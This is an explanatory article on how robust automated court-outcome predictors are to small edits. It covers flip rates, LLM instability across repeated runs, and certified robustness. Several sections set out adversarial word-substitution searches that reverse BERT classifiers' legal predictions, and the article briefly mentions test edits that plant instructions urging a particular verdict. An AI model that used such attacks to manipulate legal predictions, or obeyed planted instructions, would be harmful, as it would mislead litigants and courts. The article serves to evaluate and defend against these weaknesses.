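# How robust are automated predictions of court outcomes, and should they rest only on legally relevant facts?

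## What do legal outcome predictors do, and which changes to their input should matter?

A legal outcome predictor is a computer program that takes a text about a dispute and predicts how a court will decide the case. It may predict who wins, which article of a law someone broke, which charge fits the facts, or how long the sentence will be. Computer scientists usually call this task legal judgment prediction.

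The input text is usually a statement of facts, and the court usually wrote it. Condensing what the parties submitted is a large part of the work of judges and clerks, so a predictor that starts from the condensed version has an easier task. *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) addresses the harder task of predicting outcomes from text in the complaint, the document in which the plaintiff's lawyers open the case. It covers about 10,800 US class actions, suits in which one person sues on behalf of many.

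What counts as an outcome depends on the court. A criminal case in China yields a law article, a charge and a prison term. A claim before the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers, ends in a win, a loss or some procedural order. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and one complaint can invoke several articles at once. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, write the task for $K$ articles as

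$$p(o_1,\dots,o_K \mid f)=\prod_{k=1}^{K} p(o_k \mid f)$$

Here $f$ is the text of the facts, and $o_k$ takes one of three values: the court found a violation of article $k$, the court found none, or nobody invoked the article. The product means that the predictor treats every article as a separate question, given the facts. The court does not always do so. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) point out in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* that it often declines to rule on an alleged violation that overlaps with one it has already decided.

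### Classifiers and language models

A classifier is a model trained on past cases with known outcomes to sort new cases into the same fixed set of outcomes. Aletras and colleagues built one from 584 judgments, half of which found a violation, on three Convention articles (torture and inhuman treatment, fair trial, private and family life). They removed the part of each judgment where the court announces its decision, counted the 2,000 most frequent runs of one to four words, and grouped runs that appear in similar contexts into 30 "topics". Then they fitted a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups. It gives each run of words or topic a positive weight if it points towards a violation and a negative weight if it points away. The model predicts the outcome of a new case from the weighted total, without any legal rules entered by the researchers.

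Later classifiers replace the word counts with neural networks, whose weights nobody can interpret in this way. They still learn what the answer should be only from the labels on past cases.

A large language model (LLM) is a general text generator that needs no training on labelled cases. The user describes the case in a prompt and asks for the outcome. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, gave the Chinese model DeepSeek a short summary of the facts and a few words naming the claim, and told it to return one of three labels. An LLM can also take the law as input. Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, prompted models with the facts of Indian Supreme Court cases, then added statutes and precedents, then the lower court's ruling, then the lawyers' arguments. Long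 cases did not fit in one prompt, so the researchers split them into pieces of 2,048 words, asked for a judgment on each piece and took a majority vote. Ties went to the appellant, so the length of a document could decide the predicted winner.

### Datasets and early scores

Political scientists were already applying statistics to judges' votes in the 1950s, using features such as the gravity of the crime. The 2016 study by Aletras and colleagues was the first systematic attempt to predict a major international court's decisions from text. Its best model averaged 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Much larger collections followed. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras released about 11,500 cases from the same court in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (2019), and Xiao, Zhong and colleagues published 2,676,075 Chinese criminal cases in *CAIL2018* (2018). Nigam and colleagues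 used a collection of 34,816 Indian Supreme Court judgments from 1947 to 2020, and Watson and colleagues assembled 33,158 claims from 13,253 British tribunal judgments.

All of these datasets contain only a selection of cases. Xiao and colleagues kept only cases with a single defendant and dropped any charge that occurred fewer than 30 times. The Strasbourg data contain only cases that the court reported. In 2015 the court delivered 891 judgments on the merits and turned away roughly 83,700 applications at an earlier stage, so a predictor with 79% accuracy on the published judgments was never trained or tested on the typical application.

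Even after the filtering, some outcomes are far more common than others, so a predictor can have high accuracy even if it does badly on the rare ones. Many studies therefore report macro-F1. The F1 score for each outcome is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predictions of that outcome that were right, and recall, the share of cases with that outcome that were predicted correctly. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over all outcomes, so a rare charge counts as much as a common one.

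In the Chinese data, ten charges cover 79.0% of the cases, and the ten rarest cover 0.12%. A neural network that Xiao and colleagues tested named the right charge in 97.6% of cases, but its recall, averaged over the charges, was 21.4%. An older method based on word counts was less accurate overall, at 94.0%, but its average recall was 56.2%, which would make it much better for a defendant facing an unusual charge.

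Watson and colleagues' best classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.62 on the British tribunal claims. DeepSeek scored 0.47 with no examples in the prompt and 0.54 with five. Two legal experts, working from the same short summaries, scored about 0.51. In India, Nigam and colleagues got an F1 of 0.70 from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the facts alone and 0.74 after they added the legal materials and arguments. These figures are dated. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so its score does not show the limit of what an LLM can do with a legal file.

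### Forecasting, advising, deciding

People want predictions for three purposes, and each purpose sets its own standard for a right answer.

Forecasting means predicting what a court will decide. A forecast is correct if it matches the court's decision, even if the court decided badly. Watson and colleagues add the condition that a forecast may use only information that exists before the decision. Most research fails this condition because it relies on published judgments, which are easier for researchers to get than claim forms and case files. Aletras and colleagues, for example, could not get the applications, so they used the court's own account of the facts as a stand-in, which they called crude.

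A client who receives a forecast as part of legal advice has to decide what to do about it. Someone told that a claim will probably fail wants to know why, and whether another document or witness would help. Semo and colleagues hope that early predictions will lead plaintiffs to bring only cases with merit. A lawyer who carelessly passes on a bad prediction may be liable for it, which is one reason Valvoda and Cotterell give for wanting predictors whose reasoning a lawyer can check. Input from clients is also messier than input from lawyers. Current methods generally assume that a professional wrote the case description, according to *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark of how LLMs handle consultations with laypeople in Chinese civil cases. A tenant describing a dispute may misspell words, leave out an important date and write at length about the landlord's character.

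Helping a judge decide is a different task again, because the right answer is the one the law requires. The help can be slight. Aletras and colleagues suggested that the Strasbourg court might use predictions to prioritize cases likely to involve violations. At the other extreme, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide a simulated war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Some versions of the file made the defendant sympathetic and others did not, a difference that had no legal relevance. The judges were more lenient with the sympathetic defendant, whereas GPT-4o followed the precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic.

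Sympathy helps to predict what those 31 judges did, so ignoring it would make GPT-4o's answers worse as forecasts of their decisions. For someone who wants help deciding the appeal correctly, ignoring sympathy seems to be an advantage, at least if only legally relevant facts should count, which is disputed.

### One theft, edited four ways

An invented case makes it easier to say which changes to the input should change the answer.

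> Daniel Reed, a white man aged 34, took a drill from his neighbour's garage on Saturday morning without asking. He intended to keep it. Police found it in his flat that evening.

In England and Wales, theft requires that a person dishonestly appropriates property belonging to someone else and intends to deprive the owner of it permanently. Assuming Reed was dishonest, he is guilty on these facts. We can now make one edit at a time.

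| Edit | Original words | New words | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | neighbour's | nieghbour's | No |
| Synonym | flat | apartment | No |
| Ethnicity | white | Black | No |
| Intention | He intended to keep it. | He intended to return it the next day. | Yes, to not guilty of theft |

The typo and the synonym are immaterial edits because they leave the material facts and the applicable law unchanged, so the right answer stays the same. Synonyms need more care than typos. Changing "took" to "borrowed" suggests that Reed meant to bring the drill back, while changing it to "stole" presupposes the verdict. Both words could come from a thesaurus, so someone who knows the law has to check that a rewording is immaterial.

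In a theft case, ethnicity is an extra-legal factor, a feature of the case that the governing law does not allow to affect the result. Changing it is also an immaterial edit, but it deserves separate treatment because the harm is different. Mistakes caused by typos could affect anyone, whereas a predictor that responds to ethnicity repeatedly makes mistakes against the same people. In a race discrimination claim before the Employment Tribunal, however, ethnicity is one of the facts the claimant must put forward. Deleting references to ethnicity from every input would therefore protect some cases but remove a relevant fact from others.

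The last change is a material edit. Intention to deprive the owner permanently is a legally relevant fact, because the law makes it a condition of the result, and without it there is no theft. Only a few words differ. A measure of how similar two texts are would put this edit close to the harmless ones, so the size of a change on the page is no guide to its size in law. (In a real prosecution, Reed's intention is what the two sides would fight about. A flat statement that he intended to keep the drill tends to appear only after a court has made up its mind.)

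Whether an edit is material also depends on which outcome the system predicts. If the drill had cost £4,000 instead of £40, Reed would be just as guilty, but his sentence might well be heavier. The edit is therefore material when predicting his sentence but not when predicting the verdict.

The natural measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which an edit changes the predicted outcome. It should be near zero for the first three edits and high for the fourth. Both kinds of edit need testing, because a program that printed "guilty" for every input would pass the typo, synonym and ethnicity tests, and would also be highly accurate in a court that convicts nearly everyone.

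### What accuracy leaves open

In past cases, legally relevant facts can correlate with irrelevant ones. Suppose that most defendants in the training data who took things from garages meant to keep them. A classifier could then rely on the word "garage", score well on other cases from the same court, and still predict a conviction for the Reed who meant to return the drill on Sunday. Researchers use the term shortcut learning for reaching correct answers through cues that correlate with the outcome but have no legal bearing on it.

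In 2016, Aletras and colleagues also trained their classifier on the "Procedure" section alone, which holds general details such as the applicant's name and country of origin, along with the steps taken before the case reached a hearing. It was right about 73% of the time, against 76% for the section that tells what happened to the applicant. Leaving out most of the story lowered accuracy by only three percentage points, a hint that a classifier can score well with few of the legally relevant facts. Some of that accuracy may be legitimate, since the procedural history can show what kind of complaint it is. Giveaway text, which reveals the outcome because it was written after the decision, can raise scores in a similar way.

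Outperforming human experts does not show that a model knows the law either. On the US class actions, the model of Semo and colleagues was right 63% of the time and the lawyers 53%. But in that dataset, a "win" almost always means that the case settled, and a "loss" is usually a dismissal that nobody opposed. These two outcomes make up about 91% of the labels. The model may have learned which complaints companies prefer to settle, which is useful but is not knowledge of the law.

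Valvoda and Cotterell tested the reasons behind predictions more directly. In common law systems, a judge justifies a decision by citing earlier cases, and a classifier also depends on the earlier cases it was trained on. For each new case, they estimated how much the classifier's error would change if a given training case counted slightly more, and compared the most influential cases with the relevant precedents, including those the judge had cited. The strongest rank correlation they found was 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Judges cite selectively, so a low correlation does not prove that the classifiers relied on improper grounds. However, a higher F1 score did not go with a closer match to the judges' precedents, so F1 would not have been a reliable way to choose the classifier that reasoned most like a court.

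## How can sensitivity to small edits be measured?

To put the flip rate into a formula, write $f$ for the predictor, $x$ for the text of a case and $t$ for an edit, so that $t(x)$ is the edited text. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, use the term invariance for its complement, the expected share of cases in which the answer stays the same:

$$\mathrm{Inv}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=f(t(x))\}\big],\qquad \text{flip rate}=1-\mathrm{Inv}(f)$$

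The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases and edits. If adding a typo leaves the predicted outcome unchanged in 188 of 200 cases, invariance is 94% and the flip rate is 6%.

Both numbers depend on which edits go into the average. Chen and colleagues' immaterial edits range from synonyms and reordered sentences to invented legal authorities and planted instructions to reach a particular verdict. A predictor's answer may stay the same after every synonym swap but change after a planted instruction, so a single flip rate for all the edits would largely reflect how many of each type the researchers included. Both numbers also depend on what counts as the answer. An edit that adds a month to a predicted prison term changes the sentence but not the verdict, so Chen and colleagues compare verdicts, statutes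 and sentences separately.

### When the answer ought to change

For a material edit, Chen and colleagues require the predictor to give the new right answer, $f(t(x))=y_t$. Their formula for "change alignment" asks for less:

$$\mathrm{Align}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(t(x))\neq f(x)\}\big]$$

This is the flip rate again, except that a high value is now good. It is too weak a test, as the stolen drill case shows. When the facts are edited so that Reed intends to return the drill, the right answer changes from guilty of theft to not guilty. A predictor that switches from theft to robbery gets full credit, although Reed used no force on anyone. So does a predictor that acquits Reed when he meant to keep the drill and convicts him when he meant to return it, which is wrong both times. A predictor that acquits him in both versions gets no credit, although its second answer is right.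 A program that picks at random among ten charges would score 90%, because two random picks differ 90% of the time.

A stricter measure gives credit only if both answers are right:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=y \ \text{and}\ f(t(x))=y_t\}\big]$$

The random program now scores 1%. This measure takes more work than counting changes, which only requires knowing that the edit matters. No court has ruled on the edited case, so someone with legal training has to work out $y_t$.

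### The same question, twenty times

The formulas treat $f(x)$ as a single fixed answer. This is normally true of a trained classifier, which gives the same text the same scores each time and outputs the label with the highest score. An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token from a list of possible tokens and their probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so identical prompts should produce identical answers.

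Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether large language models answer legal questions consistently. The study has since appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law. They used 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals in which the judges split over who should win, a sign that competent lawyers could disagree. They left out very short and very long decisions, and lawsuits based on the law of a single state.

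OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into five paragraphs, about 665 words on average. Three gave the facts, and two gave each side's strongest arguments. The researchers told o1 to make both sides' arguments equally strong and not to hint at who had won. It also changed the names of people and organizations, because the LLMs in the test had almost certainly been trained on the original opinions.

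They then asked each of three LLMs every question 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature to 0 and chose values for the other settings they could control that would make the answers as repeatable as possible. Each model first reasoned step by step, and then they asked it in a second call which party should prevail. A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same party.

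| Model | Unstable on | Share | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 questions | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 | 50.4% | 46.4% |
| o1 | 14 of 50 | 28% | not reported |

The o1 model ran on only 50 questions because it was expensive, and OpenAI fixes its temperature at 1, which makes its answers more likely to vary. It was still probably steadier than GPT-4o, but the margin of error was 12 percentage points.

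The models agreed with the court about half the time, which is not surprising for cases that divided the judges, although Blair-Stanek and Van Durme expected a good model to do slightly better than 50%. They report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did so with statistical significance. But their margin of error of about one point treats each model's 10,000 answers as independent, when they come from only 500 questions and most repeats gave the same answer. Counting questions instead of answers gives a margin of roughly four points, so none of the three models is clearly better or worse than chance.

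Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only list possible reasons why a model contradicts itself at temperature 0, because the companies do not disclose how they run their models. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider may send identical calls to servers with different hardware. It may also divide the work among processors whose load varies, which changes the order of the additions. If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks, and that token affects everything the model writes afterwards.

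A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave to the same arguments. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", an ambiguous standard. The models upheld the restriction in some answers and not in others, depending on whether they found that it met this standard. A lawyer who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to suspect that the model could just as easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

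Most of the instability seems to be specific to each model. If it arose because the cases were close, it would be useful information, and the three models should have been unstable on the same questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated, but the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. However, every question in the set had divided a court, so there were no easy cases for comparison, and a wider mix might show a stronger link between instability and the closeness of a case.

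### Three ways to count contradictions

Many of GPT-4o's unstable questions had only one or two dissenting answers out of 20, so "unstable on 43% of questions" does not mean that 43% of answers would change on a second try. Other researchers use different measures, sometimes under the same name. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines "flip rate" as the share of repeated runs on the same text that differ from the majority answer. The most useful baseline for measuring the effect of an edit is repeat disagreement, the probability that two runs on the same text give different answers. If a model names party 1 with probability $p$, repeat disagreement is $2p(1-p)$.

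| How often the model gives its usual answer | Share of runs outside the majority | Repeat disagreement | Chance of at least one contradiction in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 2% | 18% |
| 95% | 5% | 9.5% | 64% |
| 70% | 30% | 42% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | almost 100% |

The last column shows why Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's percentages look so high. A model that gives its less common answer only one time in 20 will usually give it at least once in 20 runs.

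### Are newer models steadier?

Newer models have replaced all those tested in that study. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reused five of the study's questions with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others. But Suttle and Lillis varied the arguments from trial to trial, so their results do not show how often these models give conflicting answers to identical text.

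Where the law gives a clear answer, the best recent models can give the same answer every time. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the forum, the place of an accident and how sympathetic a party was. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% of cases and GPT-4o in 90%. The researchers accept a critic's point that repeated runs are more like questioning one person many times than questioning many people. Even a hundred unanimous runs on one dispute, though strong evidence of how a model decides that dispute, are weak evidence of how it would decide another.

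Consistency appears much lower in open-ended legal work. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) summarizes a study that ran each task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with settings chosen for repeatability. Consistency was 97–100% on multiple-choice questions like those in a bar exam. When the models applied legal principles to new facts, it was 17–61% on complex tasks and 62–92% on simpler ones. Two answers counted as consistent only if both the outcome and the reasoning matched, so these figures overstate how often the predicted winner would change.

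Some of the best recent measurements come from outside law, from research on LLMs that grade other models' answers (called "graders" here, though researchers call them "judges"). Like a legal outcome predictor, a grader reads competing texts and picks a winner from a short list of verdicts. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature 0. Rerunning the same comparisons unchanged altered the result (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found less variation in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 40 of 50 items.

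Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, can also give different verdicts when the input stays the same. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), 11–13% of GPT-5-mini's verdicts changed between identical passes. The amount of variation differs between current models from different companies. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three such models re-marked 15 items from Thai bar exam essays three times at temperature 0. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877.

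These reversals can be invisible in an overall score. Yorke's rerun changed the overall score by only about one point, because changes in one direction nearly cancelled changes in the other. Posner and Saran saw the same pattern when they later reran their simulated war crimes appeal with the same 100 seeds (numbers meant to make a model's random choices repeatable). GPT-4o's outcome changed for 24 of the seeds, but its overall tendency to follow precedent did not change significantly. A developer who reports accuracy over thousands of cases could call such a system stable, but a litigant with one case will care more about how often individual outcomes change.

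A repeatable answer can also be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested how models label points in contracts, with 12 responses for each of 30 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times on 25 points, but was wrong on four of them.

### What an edit adds to the noise

Suppose an LLM names party 1 as the winner in 70% of runs on the same text. Two independent runs will then disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If researchers correct a comma between the two runs, they should expect the answer to flip 42% of the time even if the comma has no effect. To avoid attributing those flips to the edit, they first need to measure how often runs on the unedited text disagree.

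Now suppose an edit lowers the 70% to 50%. A run before the edit and a run after it disagree 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. That is only 8 points more than with no edit, although the probability has moved by 20 points.

Subtracting the repeat disagreement of the original text is the obvious correction, but it can mislead badly. Every edit in this table moves the model's leaning by 20 points:

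| Share of runs naming party 1, before → after | Flip rate | Repeat disagreement before | Repeat disagreement after | Flip rate minus "before" | Flip rate minus average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% → 50% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 8 points | 4 points |
| 50% → 70% | 50% | 50% | 42% | 0 | 4 points |
| 70% → 90% | 34% | 42% | 18% | −8 points | 4 points |
| 100% → 80% | 20% | 0% | 32% | 20 points | 4 points |

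If researchers repeat only the original text, the same shift can look large, absent or even negative. If they repeat the edited text too and subtract the average, they get 4 points every time. With two possible outcomes, and shares $p$ before and $q$ after, the algebra reduces to

$$\text{flip rate}-\text{average repeat disagreement}=(p-q)^2$$

Squaring makes moderate shifts look tiny, since a 10-point shift leaves an excess of only one point. It also hides how an effect is spread over cases, which matters to a court or a law firm. An average excess of 4 points could mean that the edit moved the leaning by 20 points in every case, or that it completely reversed the answer in 4% of cases and did nothing in the others.

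To tell them apart, researchers can run each version of each case many times and compare the shares directly. But if a model is equally likely to give either answer on some case and an edit has no effect, the shares from 20 runs before and 20 after will still differ by 12.5 points on average. Comparing majority answers instead reduces the noise, but in Yagubyan's general tasks it took 11 runs, on average, for a majority to match the 50-run result with 95% probability. A majority vote also hides any shift that does not cross 50%, such as a fall from 90% to 60%.

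### Rewording against a repeat baseline

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, built the repeat baseline into a test of 25 graders. The tasks are general, not legal: deciding whether a statement is true, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages and choosing the better of two responses. Each of 880 items goes to a model under two instructions that differ only in wording, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The same items also go through with the instruction unchanged. The score is the difference between two agreement rates:

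$$\Delta\mathrm{JSS}=\mathrm{JSS}_{\text{para}}-\mathrm{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

$\mathrm{JSS}_{\text{para}}$ is the share of items on which the model's answers agree across the two wordings, and $\mathrm{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$ is the share on which they agree when the wording stays the same. On factual statements, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers agreed on every repeat and on 95.6% of rewordings, so rewording lowered agreement by 4.4 percentage points.

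Among models whose repeated runs were consistent enough to use, rewording lowered scores by an average of 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on preferred responses and 3.4 on relevance. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat anything under 2 points as too small to matter in practice. Seven of the 25 models came from one vendor, and related models tend to share weaknesses, so the researchers grouped models by vendor before testing whether the average drop exceeded 2 points, and only the drops on coherence and factual accuracy passed that test.

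Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, which leaves more room for small changes. Reducing the ratings to "high" and "low" shrank the effect by about 59%. The same would presumably apply in law, where a prison term in months can change in many more ways than a verdict can.

A noisy model can score well on this measure because its agreement is already low and has less room to fall. A model that names party 1 half the time can shift by at most 50 points, while one that always names party 1 can shift by 100. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this effect when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that lets a model carry out longer tasks. Haiku became less reliable on factual statements, with repeat agreement falling from 100% to 91%. Its sensitivity score still improved, as the measured effect of rewording fell from 4.4 points to 1.0. The researchers therefore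 do not interpret any result with repeat agreement below 90%, which excluded 11 of their 98 results.

Suttle and Lillis encountered a related problem with a different measure. They scored how much an LLM's decision depends on which of two advocates wrote the arguments, so a model that decided at random would get the same perfect score as one that consistently applied the same view of the law.

JudgeSense is a limited model for legal testing because it rewords the instruction and leaves the item unchanged, whereas an edit to a statement of facts may change what the case is about. Nobody independent of the project checked that both instructions in each of the 40 pairs require the same judgment. That check matters because an earlier version, since withdrawn, included an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers, and graders that handled it correctly looked unstable. A legal test would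 make the same mistake if it treated "took" and "borrowed" as equivalent.

### Random edits, worst-case search and guarantees

The measures described so far assess average-case robustness. Researchers choose edits without looking at how the predictor responds, then report how often the prediction changes. This is a suitable way to test robustness to accidental variation, such as a clerk's typos or a client's choice of words, provided the test edits resemble the real ones.

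An average can miss rare failures. Suppose a statement of facts contains 20 words that each have three harmless synonyms. That gives four choices in each of 20 places, or $4^{20}$ versions, about 1.1 trillion. If 100 random versions all leave the prediction unchanged, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all versions would change it. Up to about 33 billion versions could still change it, and a party who wants to win needs to find only one that changes it in their favor.

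Worst-case robustness concerns whether any edit in an allowed set changes the answer:

$$\text{share of cases } x \text{ for which some } t\in T(x) \text{ gives } f(t(x))\neq f(x)$$

Here $T(x)$ is the set of edits that count as immaterial for that case. Trying them all is usually impossible, so researchers search for one that flips the prediction, called an adversarial edit. A typical program deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the predictor's confidence. It then tries synonyms for those words, keeps whichever lowers the confidence most, and continues until the prediction flips or the options run out.

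A successful search proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is little evidence that there is none, because the program has tried perhaps a few hundred versions out of a trillion. The share of cases it flips is therefore the minimum share that can be flipped. That share also doesn't predict how often ordinary users will meet the problem, since they are not searching for it.

When an LLM gives different answers to the same text, a search for edits that change its prediction can also produce false positives. If the LLM gives its minority answer in 5% of runs, whatever the wording, a program that tries 20 edits that have no effect will still see at least one apparent flip 64% of the time. With 100 edits, it will almost always see one. Researchers have to rerun both the original text and the edited version many times before they can call the edit adversarial.

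Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no edit in $T(x)$ changes the prediction. One method computes lower and upper bounds on every value inside a neural network, covering all permitted combinations of synonyms. If the lower bound on the predicted outcome's score is above the upper bound on every other outcome's score, no combination can change the prediction. These bounds are loose and widen from layer to layer, so the method fails to certify many cases that no permitted combination would change. If a search finds edits that flip the prediction in 30 of 100 cases and a proof covers another 45, the remaining 25 are unknown.

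This kind of proof requires access to the network's weights, which companies do not release for their proprietary LLMs. Another method, which requires only the model's answers, takes the majority answer over many randomly reworded copies of the text as the prediction. It then calculates a limit on how much one more edit could shift the vote. The guarantee is statistical and applies to the majority vote, not to any single answer from the model.

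A certificate covers only the edits on its list, so a synonym certificate does not cover reordered sentences or an extra paragraph on the defendant's charity work. If the list allows "borrowed" in place of "took", a certified predictor that predicts Reed's conviction on one wording is guaranteed to predict it on the other, even though the change may be legally relevant.

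## How easily do small edits flip classifiers trained on past cases?

Researchers have tested trained classifiers mostly by searching for adversarial edits, and on some datasets the edits they found reversed half of the correct predictions. The classifiers in these tests are versions of BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. BERT first learns general patterns of language by filling in hidden words in a large collection of text, and then learns to predict outcomes from labelled cases. It is tiny compared with current LLMs, so the results are mostly of historical interest, although researchers were still building legal classifiers of this kind in 2026.

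### How a synonym can reverse a prediction

Raj and Devi (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, used a synonym search of the kind described in the previous section. Their program scores each word's influence by how far deleting it lowers the classifier's confidence:

$$I(w)=M_y(X)-M_y(X\setminus w)$$

Here $X$ is the text, $X\setminus w$ is the text without the word $w$, and $M_y$ is the classifier's confidence in its original prediction $y$. If deleting the word changes the prediction, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new outcome. An outsider can do this without seeing inside the classifier if the classifier displays its confidence.

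The program finds near-synonyms for the most influential words using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. Another neural network scores how similar each edited text is to the original, and the program discards any version that scores below 0.5, where 1 means identical.

A simple classifier can illustrate why this works. Suppose it gives each word a weight and predicts a conviction if the total is above zero. In its training data, police often found stolen goods in a "flat", so that word has a weight of +0.5, while "apartment" was too rare to get any weight. If the other words in Daniel Reed's case add up to −0.2, the classifier predicts a conviction when police find the drill in his "flat" (+0.3) and an acquittal when they find it in his "apartment" (−0.2).

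Training a classifier to predict the correct labels doesn't require it to give synonyms equal weights. *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of shortcut learning in causal terms. A judgment contains facts that determine the result under the law, but also grammar, the judge's writing habits and details such as the defendant's age. The two kinds of information occur together, so a classifier can reduce its errors by learning from either.

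### A search that halved accuracy

Raj and Devi tested four classifiers on three collections of cases. The classifiers predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights found any violation and whether the Supreme Court of India accepted at least one petition. For the US Supreme Court, they sorted cases into 14 areas of law, such as criminal procedure, rather than predicting outcomes.

BERT, RoBERTa (a similar network with more general training) and Legal-BERT (which learned from legislation, contracts and court cases) read only the last 512 tokens of each text. The fourth classifier, H-BERT, read the whole text in overlapping pieces and was usually the most accurate. These are its accuracy scores, in percent:

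| H-BERT's training | Text | Human rights | US Supreme Court | Indian Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 81.0 | 78.0 | 74.9 |
| Ordinary | Edited by the search | 39.2 | 43.2 | 37.2 |
| With back-translated cases | Edited by the search | 46.1 | 45.0 | 42.0 |
| With adversarial edits | Original | 83.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 |
| With adversarial edits | Edited by the search | 69.3 | 61.5 | 58.3 |

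If the 1,000 edited cases in each test were typical, the search reversed about half of the ordinary H-BERT's correct predictions. Plain BERT did worse, with its accuracy on the Indian cases falling from 67.2% to 22.6%. Accuracy can fall below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question because the search targets correct predictions. Legal pre-training gave little protection. Legal-BERT had the highest accuracy on the unedited human rights cases, at 83.4%, but the search reduced it to 36.3%.

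The human rights texts average about 1,600 words and the Indian ones about 3,200, but Raj and Devi do not report how many words the program changed, so it is hard to tell how small the edits were. They also do not report any check by a human reader. In one of their two examples, the program changed "failed to tell" to "faulted to tell", which is not English. The original sentence, which begins "He companyld number possibly have failed", was already damaged, apparently because a clean-up program had mangled "could not". The classifier was therefore learning from a sentence that had lost its negation. In the other example, the program changed "the statement of the appellant" to "the statements of the appellant". That is harmless in most cases, but not in one that depends on whether the appellant told the police the same story twice.

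### Where the 14.40% comes from

Chen, Zhang and colleagues made even smaller edits, hiding one word or punctuation mark at a time without looking for the most damaging choice. In their best-known example, Legal-BERT predicted no violation in a human rights case, but predicted violations of six articles after they hid a single square bracket before the words "the first applicant".

They designed eight such tests with advice from legal experts. Two remove the number at the start of a paragraph or the dot after it. The other six hide a function word, any single word, a punctuation mark, an auxiliary verb, an article or a preposition. The preposition test skips "of", which can show who owns something, and "for", which can show what someone meant to do. For some of the tests, the experts said only that the edit would leave the judgment unchanged in most circumstances.

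The results appear as a "certified ratio", which sounds like the certificates described in the previous section but involves no proof. It is the share of predictions that stayed the same under the edits the researchers tried, including wrong predictions that stayed wrong, so it guarantees nothing about any other edit. Subtracting it from 100% gives the flip rate:

| Edit | Legal-BERT, human rights | Longformer, human rights | Legal-BERT, contract clauses |
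|---|---|---|---|
| Hide any one word | 0.34% | 18.11% | 11.27% |
| Hide a function word | 0.22% | 8.54% | 5.19% |
| Hide a preposition | 0.22% | 8.51% | 5.12% |
| Hide a punctuation mark | 0.18% | 8.41% | 3.24% |
| Hide an article | 0.21% | 3.49% | 1.56% |
| Hide an auxiliary verb | 0.26% | 0.90% | 1.52% |
| Remove a paragraph number | 0.21% | not reported | not reported |
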